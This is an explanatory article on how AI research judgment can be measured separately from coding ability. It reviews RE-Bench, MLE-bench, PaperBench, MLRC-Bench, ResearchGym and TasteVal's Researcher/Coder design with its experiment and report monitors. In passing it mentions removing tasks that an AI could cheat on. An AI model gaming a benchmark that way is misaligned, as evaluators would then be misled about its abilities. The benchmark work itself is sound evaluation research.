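# Measuring research judgment in AI systems separately from coding ability

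## What is research judgment, and why measure it apart from coding?

Research judgment is the ability to choose problems, design experiments, predict their results and draw the right conclusions. Many researchers call it "research taste". Machine learning research also requires implementation, which means turning a described experiment into working code, running it and fixing what breaks. Human researchers usually need some of both, and for a long time there was little reason to measure them separately.

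That changed when language models learned to program. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a terminal, files and the web in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. Its scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the instructions and some form of memory. Agents now do a good deal of the coding in AI research, and AI companies hope to hand them the rest. AI research automation, the use of AI systems to improve AI systems, attracts attention because the improved systems could then make further improvements. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers about this feedback loop, and they trace to it the expectation that AI will outdo every earlier technological revolution.

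How close AI is to automating AI research depends on what one counts as research. In *Automating AI Research*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, Clark (2026) points to dramatic progress on tests such as CORE-Bench, in which an agent receives the code behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. This work is fiddly and a real part of research, but it is almost entirely implementation, because the paper's authors had already chosen the question and designed the experiment.

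### One experiment, step by step

A sample task in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research judgment, is to train a language model to predict text in nine languages. The model has about 33.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the training program is fixed apart from a few settings. The researcher chooses 500 million tokens (word fragments) to train on from a pool of roughly 5 billion. The pool comes from the raw web and includes navigation menus, cookie notices and spam. The score is the model's average prediction error on clean text. Mandarin and Zulu count equally in that average, although the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu.

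Judgment enters this experiment in five places: choosing the problem, proposing an idea, designing the experiment, predicting the result and interpreting it.

The benchmark's makers chose the problem when they decided to devote forty hours of GPU time to selecting training text, although working on the model's architecture might have been more useful. The researcher then needs an idea. One option is to remove junk pages. Another is to give every language an equal share of the training tokens, about 55.5 million each, because the scoring rule counts Zulu as much as Mandarin. It makes sense to separate choosing a problem from finding an idea, since a person can be right that data selection matters and still not know what to select.

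Designing the experiment means turning the idea into a comparison that could support the idea or count against it. The first run in Jaffe and Sherburn's example is deliberately simple, to give later runs a baseline. Each language gets an equal share, filled with the first documents in its pool, with no filtering and every setting at its default. If the researcher had changed the shares and removed the spam at the same time, a lower error could have come from either change. The design must also settle what to do when the Zulu documents run out (here, return to the start of the pool, which means reading it more than four times) and which figures to report (here, the error for each language as well as the average).

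An experienced researcher will guess the result of a training run before it begins. For example, they might guess that a fourth pass over the same Zulu pages will teach the model very little, and that the budget would do more good elsewhere. Good guesses save money because researchers can skip runs whose results they can predict.

To implement the experiment, someone has to write code that reads sixteen compressed files per language, counts tokens, recycles the short pools, shuffles the documents and launches the training, and then debug any crashes. A competent programmer could do all this from the written description without having an opinion on whether the experiment was a good idea.

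Suppose a later run with the spam removed ends with an average error 0.01 lower. The filter may have caused the improvement, but so could the order in which the documents arrived, and a careful researcher would reshuffle them and train again before believing the result. The figures for each language might also show German getting better and Zulu getting worse, because the filter removed too much of the small pool of Zulu text. The researcher then has to decide whether to repair the filter, drop it or apply it only to languages with more text, and the cycle starts again.

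### Three ways of drawing the line

Jaffe and Sherburn use "research taste" for skill at finding interesting problems, designing experiments and working out what the results mean. Their benchmark gives every participant the problem, so it doesn't measure skill at finding one. They call the part they do measure "experimental taste" and define it by how much computing time it saves. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time for experiments counts as having twice the expert's taste.

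Parv Mahajan and colleagues use a wider definition in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, which presented TastyBench in December 2025. They define taste as the intuition and good judgment that guide a researcher whenever "an open-ended decision arises without an obvious way to find the right answer". They drew partly on *My Research Process* by Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, who argues that taste is far broader than picking the right problem at the outset. They divide it into strategic taste, which is choosing what to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to go about it. TastyBench tests strategic taste.

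Both efforts came after an attempt to map AI researchers' work. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. He described the core of their work as a cycle of four stages: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments and analysing results. Mahajan and colleagues later classed the first and last stages as "non-engineering" and the middle two as "engineering".

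Owen uses "designing experiments" to mean building them: writing the prototype, making it run efficiently and debugging it. Jaffe and Sherburn use the term for what Owen calls "detailed planning", which is part of the hypothesis stage in Owen's scheme. A reader who relied on the labels alone would classify the same activity as engineering in one source and as taste in the other.

| Part of judgment | Owen | TastyBench | Jaffe and Sherburn |
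|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | High-level planning | Strategic taste, the kind it tests | In the definition, not in the benchmark |
| Proposing an idea | High-level planning | Between strategic and tactical | Tested within a given problem |
| Designing the experiment | Detailed planning | Tactical taste, not tested | Tested |
| Predicting the result | Not listed separately | The question behind the test | A separate side test |
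| Interpreting the result | Analysing results | In the broad definition, not tested | Tested |

These differences affect what we can conclude from a score. A model could do very well on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks but be very bad at finding problems worth working on, and a model that excelled at TastyBench might still misread a noisy training curve.

Owen's interviews also contain the best argument against separating judgment from coding too firmly. The stages of research nest inside one another. A researcher debugging a prototype forms a hypothesis about the cause and designs a small experiment to check it, so debugging also takes judgment. One participant doubted that handing over the coding would help at all with truly new work, because writing the code oneself exposes all the decisions that matter later when something goes wrong. The line between judgment and implementation is a simplification,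 although the researchers had little trouble telling planning from coding when they described their days.

All eight also expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation. Six stressed that planning and hypotheses are extremely important to a project, but the interviews suggested that these get little dedicated time, while engineering and debugging take up most of the day. A measure of automation that counts hours saved will therefore mostly measure coding.

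### Why one score misleads

Yilin Huang argued for separate measurement in a 2026 position paper, *Why AI R&D Benchmarks Need to Measure Research Judgment Separately*. Jaffe and Sherburn cite it when they divide AI research into implementation and taste. A combined score can overstate or understate research judgment.

A benchmark that records only the final result can give the same score to two agents with very different research judgment. For example, one agent's ideas might work one time in twenty and another's one time in five. If the first codes fast enough to run sixty experiments while the second runs fifteen, each can expect three successes. But at a company where a single serious training run occupies a large cluster for days, nobody can try sixty ideas, so the agent with better judgment has a large advantage. This is why Mahajan and colleagues describe taste as a multiplier on computing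 power.

Something like this substitution may occur in practice. Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 4.8 working alone with the same model directing a separate coding agent. Working alone, the model carried out roughly three times as many training runs on the same computing budget, but its efficiency was statistically indistinguishable. Similar scores can therefore come from quite different ways of working, though the comparison doesn't establish that quantity made up for quality, because the two arrangements also differed in other ways.

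Bad code can also hide good research choices. *EXP-Bench* (2025) contains 461 tasks based on research questions from published AI papers, and it grades agents separately on design, implementation, execution and conclusion. Suppose an agent designs an experiment well, but its code fails and it reaches a wrong conclusion. Pass-or-fail marking would record only a failure, and a reader would reasonably but wrongly infer that the agent could not design the experiment. Separate marks help, but an agent whose code never runs has no results to interpret, so its skill at interpretation remains unknown.

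A cleaner remedy is to vary the source of the ideas and have the same agent write the code. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues did this in MLRC-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research competitions. They ran a coding agent alone, then with ideas from a second AI system, then with ideas from humans. Because the same agent writes the code each time, differences in the results reflect the ideas much more directly. This holds only if the agent can implement the ideas it receives, since an excellent idea that is too hard for it will still look like a bad one.

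### What counts as the right answer

Grading research judgment requires a ground truth to score answers against. A ground truth is often simple to find for code, but the three candidates for judgment each have a serious weakness.

Measured results are the most convincing evidence. The researcher proposes an experiment, and somebody runs it and checks whether the score goes up. But experiments take time and computing power, which pushes benchmark makers towards small problems with quick answers. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks fit on one GPU and typically take under ten minutes to score, and they acknowledge that work at the leading companies is much larger and seldom offers such a clear signal of progress.

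Experts can judge questions that no quick experiment can settle, such as which of two research proposals deserves funding, but they disagree with each other. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Although Anthropic looked for pairs on which experienced researchers would agree, it estimated that human researchers match the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. Favoring such pairs also leaves fewer contested ones, where good judgment may matter most. A model that matched the experts perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

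The remaining candidate is later recognition, usually measured by citations. Citation data is easy to collect because the records already exist, and it can cover problem choice, which measured results rarely do. Mahajan and colleagues used how quickly papers gather citations, but they themselves called the measure flawed. Citations reflect fashion and famous names as well as quality, and a sound negative result may receive very few.

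Recognition also takes years, so tests based on it are usually retrospective, meaning they use work whose outcome is already known. A model may have seen the answers, or similar ones, in training and so answer from memory rather than insight, a problem called contamination. A prospective test avoids much of this problem by asking for the judgment before the outcome exists. Jaffe and Sherburn say that no benchmark before theirs was at once prospective, scored against real outcomes and separate from coding.

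### Verifiable rewards and warning thresholds

The same difficulty affects training. Developers improve language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. A verifiable reward is one that a program can check automatically, such as whether code passes its tests. Coding offers enormous numbers of these rewards with almost no effort. In the nine-language experiment, a script can confirm within moments that the selected text obeys the rules. It takes hours of training to learn whether filtering was the right thing to try, and the answer may still be unclear because nobody sees the results of the experiments the researcher passed over. This is some reason, though not proof, to expect coding skill to improve faster than judgment.

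It also explains why coding is the natural place to set a warning threshold. This is a measured level that, once reached, obliges a company or government to take a stated step, such as tightening security or informing a regulator. Policy writers call these promises if-then commitments. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in a call for research proposals that such commitments rely on accurate tests of capability, and that current testing may not be mature enough to support them.

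A coding threshold might include tasks like the two that Owen showed his interviewees. In one, an agent must replace the attention mechanism in an existing language model, the part that relates each word to others in the text, with a sparser version, then retrain the model and report how it performs. In the other, the agent must find a timing error in code that runs on a GPU. Five of the eight researchers thought that AI able to automate work like the attention task would significantly accelerate AI research, and six thought the same about the debugging task. The sceptics mostly found the tasks too simple. A company could collect a hundred such problems and commit to act once an agent solves ninety of them without help.

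A warning threshold based on coding ability would trigger when agents can carry out any experiment a human describes, but it would not detect when they no longer need a human to describe the experiment. The second change might follow the first by a month at one company and by five years at another, and the threshold would warn both companies only of the first.

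## What do RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench measure?

RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench are among the best-known tests of whether an agent can carry out a machine learning project by itself. The agent gets a task and a computer, works for hours and receives a grade for what it hands in. None of the three was designed to isolate research judgment, so anyone who wants to learn about judgment from a score must first work out how much of it the task requires.

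### RE-Bench

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published RE-Bench in 2024. It has seven open-ended tasks, which METR calls environments. *SEAR* (2026), a paper on robotics agents, summarises the agent's goal as improving a given machine learning system within a time budget. On most tasks, the agent can run a scoring function at any time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes this function as a perfect measure of the agent's performance on the task.

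In one environment, the agent must build a small language model that fills in missing words, without using division or exponentiation. This rules out a standard transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, because it needs both operations to calculate how strongly each word should influence the others. The agent has to find a substitute that still trains properly, and its score depends on how well the finished model predicts the missing words.

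Each environment measures something different, such as prediction error or running time, so METR converts the results to a common scale:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

An agent that improves nothing scores 0, one that matches METR's reference solution scores 1, and one that beats it scores above 1. For example, if a program initially takes 100 seconds to run and the reference solution cuts that to 40, an agent that cuts it to 55 scores 0.75.

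RE-Bench compares AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. When both had a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents. With 32 hours, split across several attempts of which only the best counted, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

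The agents' early lead is easy to explain, since they write and test code far faster than people do, and a person may spend much of the first two hours reading. It is harder to say why the experts gained more from extra time. They may have shown better judgment, learning from early failures and choosing better experiments later. But the scores would look the same if the agents had lost track of their earlier work, or had broken their own code and failed to repair it.

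Zhang and colleagues also point out that six of the seven tasks involve language modelling, so a high score may not carry over to other areas of machine learning.

RE-Bench compared human experts with agents from 2024, so it can't show whether current agents still fall behind people when given eight hours. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that progress on RE-Bench during 2025 was slower than two of the project's forecasters had predicted.

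### MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into tests for agents. Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions, where organisers publish data and a measure of success, and competitors submit predictions. The OpenAI team screened 586 competitions by hand to choose the 75. The topics include the breakdown of mRNA vaccines and the detection of ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

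The agent receives the competition's description, its training data and a machine with one GPU. It has 24 hours to submit a file of predictions for test examples whose answers it hasn't seen. A tool checks whether the file is valid but doesn't reveal the score, so the agent has to set aside some of its training data to estimate how well it is doing.

Kaggle awards medals by rank, and MLE-bench gives the agent whatever medal its result would have earned in the original competition. The agent is therefore compared with everyone who entered. Many of these people had weeks or months to work, though all were limited to the tools available at the time. Bronze requires a place in the top 40% if there were fewer than 250 teams, but in the top 10% if there were a thousand or more. The main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won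 medals in more than 75 competitions.

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt in which OpenAI's model o3 had to sort offensive comments into types such as threats and insults. It planned to adapt an existing language model and add two known techniques that make training more robust. The first script crashed after 31 seconds because it used a setting that the language model didn't support. The agent removed the setting, trained for two hours and scored 0.993 on its own check, where 1 is perfect. Then it began to plan improvements. A medal rewards the combination of judgment, such as choosing the techniques, and implementation, such as fixing the crash.

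In the original tests, the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle. It earned medals in 16.9% of competitions, and in 34.1% with eight attempts at each. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE but only 0.8% with a general-purpose scaffold. Chan and colleagues found that agents did well where familiar methods were enough, but had trouble debugging and recovering from mistakes.

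Scores have since risen a lot. *The FM Agent* (2025) reported medals in 43.56% of all 75 competitions. In June 2026, *EurekAgent* (2026) described an agent that won medals in six of seven competitions selected from MLE-bench Lite, the 22 competitions that Chan and colleagues had rated least complex. The agent made only one run at each, so the result can't replace a full score, but it leaves little room for improvement on those seven. The benchmark is still in use. In August 2026, *ScienceFlow* (2026) compared a new agent with the official leaderboard, although its agent could use two GPUs.

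These medals need careful interpretation. Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that the gap between a bronze medal and the best human score is often below 3%, so a tiny improvement can decide the outcome. Their agents beat every human entrant in a few competitions that are more than ten years old, but most of the agents they tested won no medals in competitions held after 2022. Newer competitions may be harder, but solutions to the old ones have also had more time to enter models' training data.

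To test for such contamination, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, going from 8.5% to 8.4%. This suggests that contamination did little to inflate GPT-4o's score, but the result may not hold for later models, which may have seen far more discussion of the winning entries.

### PaperBench

PaperBench, also from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can replicate published research. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers that were featured prominently at a major machine learning conference in 2024. The agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors. It must write the code from scratch, without looking at the authors' code, and submit a program that reproduces the results. OpenAI then runs the program on a fresh machine, so an agent can't get credit for copying numbers from the paper.

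Grading follows a tree of requirements, which OpenAI wrote with one of the paper's authors. The top of the tree covers the whole paper, and lower levels cover its main contributions, then individual experiments, and finally requirements small enough for an expert to check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have a total of 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves. Some leaves cover whether the right code exists, some whether it ran, and some whether the results agree with the paper. The agent never sees the tree, so it has to work out for itself what matters.

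Each leaf passes or fails. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, with weights based on each part's importance to the paper, not its difficulty. Suppose a tree has a main experiment with weight 3 and a side experiment with weight 1. The agent writes and runs the code for the main experiment but gets the wrong result, so it passes two of three equally weighted leaves and scores 2/3 on that branch. It never starts the side experiment. Its total is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 50%. With equal weights on the two branches, it would have been 33%. The weighting therefore rewards a modest amount of judgment, because an agent scores higher if it spends its time on the important parts.

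A human expert can need tens of hours to grade one attempt, so OpenAI uses a language model instead. For each leaf, the AI grader reads the paper, the whole tree, the requirement and the ten most relevant files. Starace and colleagues compared AI and human verdicts on five partly finished replications. The grader they chose, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of the grader's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds. A perfect grader would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. Mistakes on single leaves should partly cancel out over a whole tree, unless the grader is consistently too generous or too harsh.

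The best agent in the main experiment, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%. Scores depended on the scaffold, as with MLE-bench. Most models tended to stop early, so the researchers tried a version that removed the option to stop and told the agent to work in small steps. This raised o1's score to 24.4% and lowered Claude's to 16.1%.

For the human comparison, OpenAI recruited eight people who had a machine learning PhD or were studying for one. Three of them attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three continued. On the three papers with complete data, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model led at first but improved little after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. Starace and colleagues note that this resembles the RE-Bench results, and suggest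 that o1 was good at writing a lot of code quickly but bad at working out how to improve it afterwards.

PaperBench was still in use in April 2026, when *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* tested a new agent on it. The agent had 24 hours instead of the original 12 and used a different GPU, and GPT-5.4 graded its work. These changes make new scores hard to compare with the original 21.0%, even though the tree of requirements is the same. The models behind the original scores are also long out of date.

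### How much judgment each benchmark requires

| Part of judgment | RE-Bench | MLE-bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Proposing an idea | Left to the agent | Left to the agent, though good ideas are often public | Supplied by the paper |
| Designing the experiment | Agent chooses what to try; the measure of success is supplied | Agent also designs its own checks; the final measure is supplied | Mostly supplied |
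| Predicting the result | Useful but not graded | Useful but not graded | Supplied, because the paper reports the results |
| Interpreting the result | Easy where there is a scoring function | Agent must interpret its own checks | Agent compares its results with the paper's |

None of these benchmarks requires an agent to choose a problem. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this about MLE-bench, noting that Kaggle competitions come with a clear problem, clean data and an agreed measure of success, whereas real AI research often involves working out the data and the measure.

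PaperBench requires the least judgment of the three, because the paper being replicated already provides the idea, the experimental design and the conclusions. One rubric item, for instance, requires that removing a certain term lowers the average score, so the right conclusion is fixed in advance. The agent still has to fill gaps in the description, decide what to do first and work out why any of its results differ from the paper's. Explaining those differences is real diagnostic work, but a researcher facing a new question doesn't have the answer to check against.

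RE-Bench and MLE-bench both require the agent to come up with its own ideas, and they differ mainly in how easily it can find out whether an idea worked. In most RE-Bench tasks, the agent can get an exact score at any time, so an agent with no sense of which ideas are promising can try many and keep whatever improves the score. In MLE-bench, the agent has to estimate its own score, and a careless check can make a bad method look good. MLE-bench therefore tests the interpretation of results a little more, although familiar methods do well in many of the competitions.

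Predicting results would help an agent use its time well in either benchmark, but neither requires predictions, and the early agents showed little sign of making them. Chan and colleagues found that agents rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run, and sometimes launched jobs that overloaded the machine and ended the attempt.

### Does a wider range of ideas help?

Audran-Reiss and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to get information about ideas out of MLE-bench. They collected 11,000 attempts by six language models in two kinds of scaffold. Each attempt began with up to five initial ideas, and the researchers recorded which type of model the agent planned to train in each. They then measured how varied these plans were with Shannon entropy:

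H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of plans that use model type i. H is 0 if an agent always plans the same type, 3 if it spreads its plans evenly over eight types, and 4 if it spreads them evenly over sixteen.

Agents with more varied plans won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This correlation could easily mislead, because the results fell into two clusters. The stronger language models had more varied ideas and won more medals, but they may have won the medals for other reasons, such as writing better code.

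The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment. They used one language model, DeepSeek R1, in two scaffolds on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, with ten runs of each. The normal instructions encouraged the agent to vary its ideas. In the altered version, the researchers replaced this encouragement with an instruction to propose similar ideas. The share of competitions in which the agent's five ideas covered no more than two model types then rose from about 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% in one scaffold and from 47.0% to 38.6% in the other.

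This is good evidence that variety helps, but much of the benefit came because variety protected agents from their own programming failures. Audran-Reiss and colleagues estimate that two competitions account for around half the drop. Both involved converting written text into its spoken form, one in English and one in Russian. The agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried to use one language model, T5, and couldn't get it to work before time ran out. The agents with varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other plans to fall back on.

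Variety also differs from judgment. A researcher with excellent judgment might propose one idea and be right, while an agent that picks ideas at random will score very high on entropy. Variety is most useful to someone who can't tell in advance which idea will work. *FML-bench* (2025), a separate set of research tasks, partly supports this reading. Among agents built on the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. When the scaffold stayed the same and the language model changed, variety was no longer decisive, because other abilities such as reasoning and coding also mattered.

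Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect the choice of ideas to matter more as coding improves, and they recommend repeating the experiment with models that code better. They also suggest using one model for the ideas and another for the code, since changing a single model's instructions may affect both its ideas and its code. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes this setup on MLE-bench. The natural next step is to pair every model being tested for its ideas with the same coding model.

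### Withholding the published method

Another way to make a benchmark depend more on ideas is to use a problem that researchers have already solved and hide the solution. The agent then has to invent a method, and the benchmark's makers know how well a good method can do.

MLRC-Bench consists of seven competitions from machine learning conferences, on topics such as combining several language models into one and making a model forget part of its training data. Zhang and colleagues chose problems they thought needed new methods. The agent receives a simple working solution and may edit only the code that contains the method. It tests its versions on practice data, and the one that does best goes on to a hidden test. Scores use the same kind of scale as RE-Bench, with the simple solution at 0 and the best human entry at 100.

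The best agent, which used a Gemini model from December 2024, averaged only 9.3. It scored 43.1 on predicting rainfall from satellite data, and without that competition its average falls to 3.7. GPT-4o scored even higher on rainfall, at 47.5, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because similar solutions are easy to find online. If so, the best result on a benchmark meant to require invention may have come largely from recall.

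When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from top competitors and leading papers, its average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5, while ideas from another AI system raised it to 7.1. The drop is weak evidence that the human ideas were bad, because the agents often couldn't carry them out. In the attempts the researchers examined closely, the Gemini agent fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running code. Over repeated attempts, the human ideas did make it more likely that at least one attempt would close 5% of the gap to the best human entry.

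Zhang and colleagues also had a language model rate how innovative each solution was. These ratings had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well the solutions worked.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took the same approach with published papers. They narrowed 1,387 prominent conference papers from 2025 down to five, on subjects including reinforcement learning and explaining predictions about time series. For each paper, they kept the data, the scoring code and the older methods used for comparison, but removed the paper's own method. The agent has to beat the older methods. The tasks run on a single GPU, whereas RE-Bench can require eight. Agents could search the web only for material from before October 2024, and the researchers blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

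An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, 15 in all, and beat the best older method in only one. In continual learning, where a model must learn new things without forgetting old ones, the agent started with the code for an older method that reached an accuracy of 86.8%. The agent's best run reached 80.4%, and the published method reached 88.0%.

The one success was on explaining time series predictions, an impressive result for an agent working alone, though not a clear win over the published method. The agent scored 0.589 against the published method's 0.463 on one of the task's two measures, but its best result on the other was 0.525, below the older method's 0.573.

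Garikaparthi and colleagues then tested whether ideas or execution had held the agent back by giving it a short description of the hidden method's central idea, without any code. If the agent had lacked only the idea, its scores should have risen sharply. On one task, splitting scientific text into units that a model can process, its score rose from about 49% to 83% of the published method's but stayed below the older method's. On the other tasks, the hint made little difference or the agent did worse. In a reinforcement learning task, the agent's plan showed that it had understood the idea, which was to train on artificially generated experience. But its generator never produced any, and the agent scored 71, compared with 4,101 for the published method.

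They conclude that execution was a greater obstacle than ideas. This seems right for that agent, but the test is small, with roughly one hinted run per task, and ordinary runs varied enormously. It also can't show that the agent's own ideas were good. If an agent can't build a method known to work, we learn very little about whether it would have thought of that method.

The most direct evidence about judgment in ResearchGym is what the agents tried. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, every agent combined the same two familiar techniques and gave the result a new name. On matching images with text, every method relied on making the model's predictions more confident. The agents rarely searched the literature for inspiration, though the instructions encouraged it. They settled on one approach early, often one suggested by the code they were working with, and made small changes to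 it.

Some agents also misread their own experiments. One that could run several jobs at once saw empty logs, assumed that its three jobs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. Another checked a training run more than 55 times without noticing that it had stalled. Better tools might prevent some of these mistakes, but a careful researcher would have found out what was wrong before deciding what to do next.

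Newer products had similar problems. The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and found neither reliable, though Codex was noticeably better at debugging. Models have improved a great deal since then, but retesting on the same five tasks would risk contamination, because the papers are from 2025 and a model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on them.

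### Can a high score count as good judgment?

A high score on PaperBench doesn't show that an agent has good research judgment, because the agent could replicate all 20 papers perfectly without coming up with an idea worth testing.

High scores on RE-Bench and MLE-bench are weak evidence of research judgment. An agent that spent its 24 hours on MLE-bench trying hopeless methods would not win many medals, so a successful agent must have chosen some sensible ones. But those methods may be standard, or the agent may have made up for poor choices by trying a great many ideas. The usual scores don't measure how many it tried.

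ResearchGym and MLRC-Bench come closer to measuring research judgment. If an agent regularly beat the older methods on problems it could not have seen in training, that would be hard to explain unless the agent had good ideas. But the result would cover only problems that someone else chose and that a computer can score within hours.

Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench, and Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench, as measures of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A rising score on either benchmark is a reason to think that agents can do more of the engineering in AI research, but it is weak evidence that they can also decide which research to do.

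## Can judgment be isolated by giving every model the same programmer?

Most research benchmarks give an agent a single score for its ideas and its code. If every model directed the same programmer, differences in their scores would come mainly from the experiments they chose and the conclusions they drew. TasteVal, which P-Zero Research published in October 2026, works this way. Jaffe and Sherburn used it to compare 20 language models with 24 human experts, who directed the same programmer under the same limits.

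### The Researcher and the Coder

The model under test plays the Researcher. It describes an experiment in ordinary prose, reads the report that comes back and decides what to try next. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 working in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The Coder has no information about whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

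The Researcher has a command line for reading files and keeping notes, and it can search the web. It can't use Python or any other command that would let it run an experiment itself, and it never sees the Coder's code.

The nine-language task described earlier shows how this works. Jaffe and Sherburn could publish it because it isn't in the test. In their sample exchange, the Researcher's first message describes the unfiltered baseline run in full, including how to count tokens and which figures to report, but leaves out functions and code structure. The Coder can follow these instructions without an opinion on how to choose training data.

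Suppose the second message asked only for the low-quality pages to go. The Coder would have to decide which pages are low quality, and that is most of the problem. A better message would state a rule, such as dropping any page where most lines have fewer than five words. Or it could name a public language model to rank the pages and say what share to keep. (The task's rules allow pretrained models to rank documents, but not to write new text.)

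An experiment monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, reads each description before the Coder does. It rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the Coder or dictate code. It also blocks any experiment that would reveal the hidden test data. A rejection uses no GPU time and comes with reasons, so the Researcher can revise and resubmit. On 30 descriptions from trial runs, the monitor agreed with the benchmark's makers every time.

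A report monitor checks what the Coder sends back to the Researcher. The Coder may report measurements, plots and bugs it fixed, but it may not explain a result or suggest a next step. The Coder scores each submission on both validation and test data, but the Researcher sees only the validation score, so the monitor also checks reports for test scores. Only the test score counts at the end, so a Researcher that fits its choices to chance patterns in the validation data gains little.

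Some experiments run for hours without visible output, so the Researcher can ask a Liaison about progress. The Liaison is a model that reads the Coder's log and answers these questions without giving advice. All 24 experts used it, asking a median of 28 questions each. Models used it in only 69% of their runs, with a median of four questions in those runs.

The separation isn't perfect. Two correct implementations of the same description can differ in small ways that affect the score. The report monitor reads only the main text, so it could miss a hint in an attachment. Claude models might also communicate more easily with a Claude Coder. Rejection counts are a crude test of this, but they show little sign of it, with 0.60 rejections per run for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.52 for Claude Opus 5.5.

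### Eight private tasks and 24 experts

TasteVal has eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret. The tasks involve text and images and include choosing training data, training language models from scratch, adapting existing models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote every task themselves, spending about 30 hours on each, and discarded or fixed tasks that a person or an AI could cheat on. They also chose tasks where the best possible score is far above what an expert reaches, so a very strong model still has room to improve. Secrecy protects the tasks from contamination but prevents outsiders from judging how closely they resemble real research.

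Each run is limited to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, and 120 hours of elapsed time. The GPU hours are used up only while the chip is busy, so time spent thinking counts only toward the 120 hours. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, which leaves an average of less than two GPU hours for each.

The experts had done research directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing the relevant literature, having seen only a brief summary of the problem. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

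This is a demanding standard, because each model's result averages six runs per task while the human result is the best of several people's. But the experts also had to get used to an unfamiliar programmer. In the best expert runs, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of about 49 proposed experiments. Across all the experts, three quarters of rejections were for missing details, and the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten, so the experts were evidently learning what the Coder needed as they worked. Since a rejection used none of the GPU budget, rejections probably frustrated the experts more than they lowered their scores.

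### The compute multiplier and the performance multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

Two runs seldom end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the worse run's final score. They count the worse run as using its whole budget to reach that score, then find when the better run first reached it.

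For example, suppose the best expert finishes a task with a score of 1 after 40 hours. A model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the model had instead finished after 40 hours with a score that the expert reached in 10 hours, its multiplier would be 10/40, or 0.25x.

A multiplier of 2x means the same result in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean the same result with half as many GPUs, because more time allows more rounds of learning from results, while more GPUs only allow more experiments in each round.

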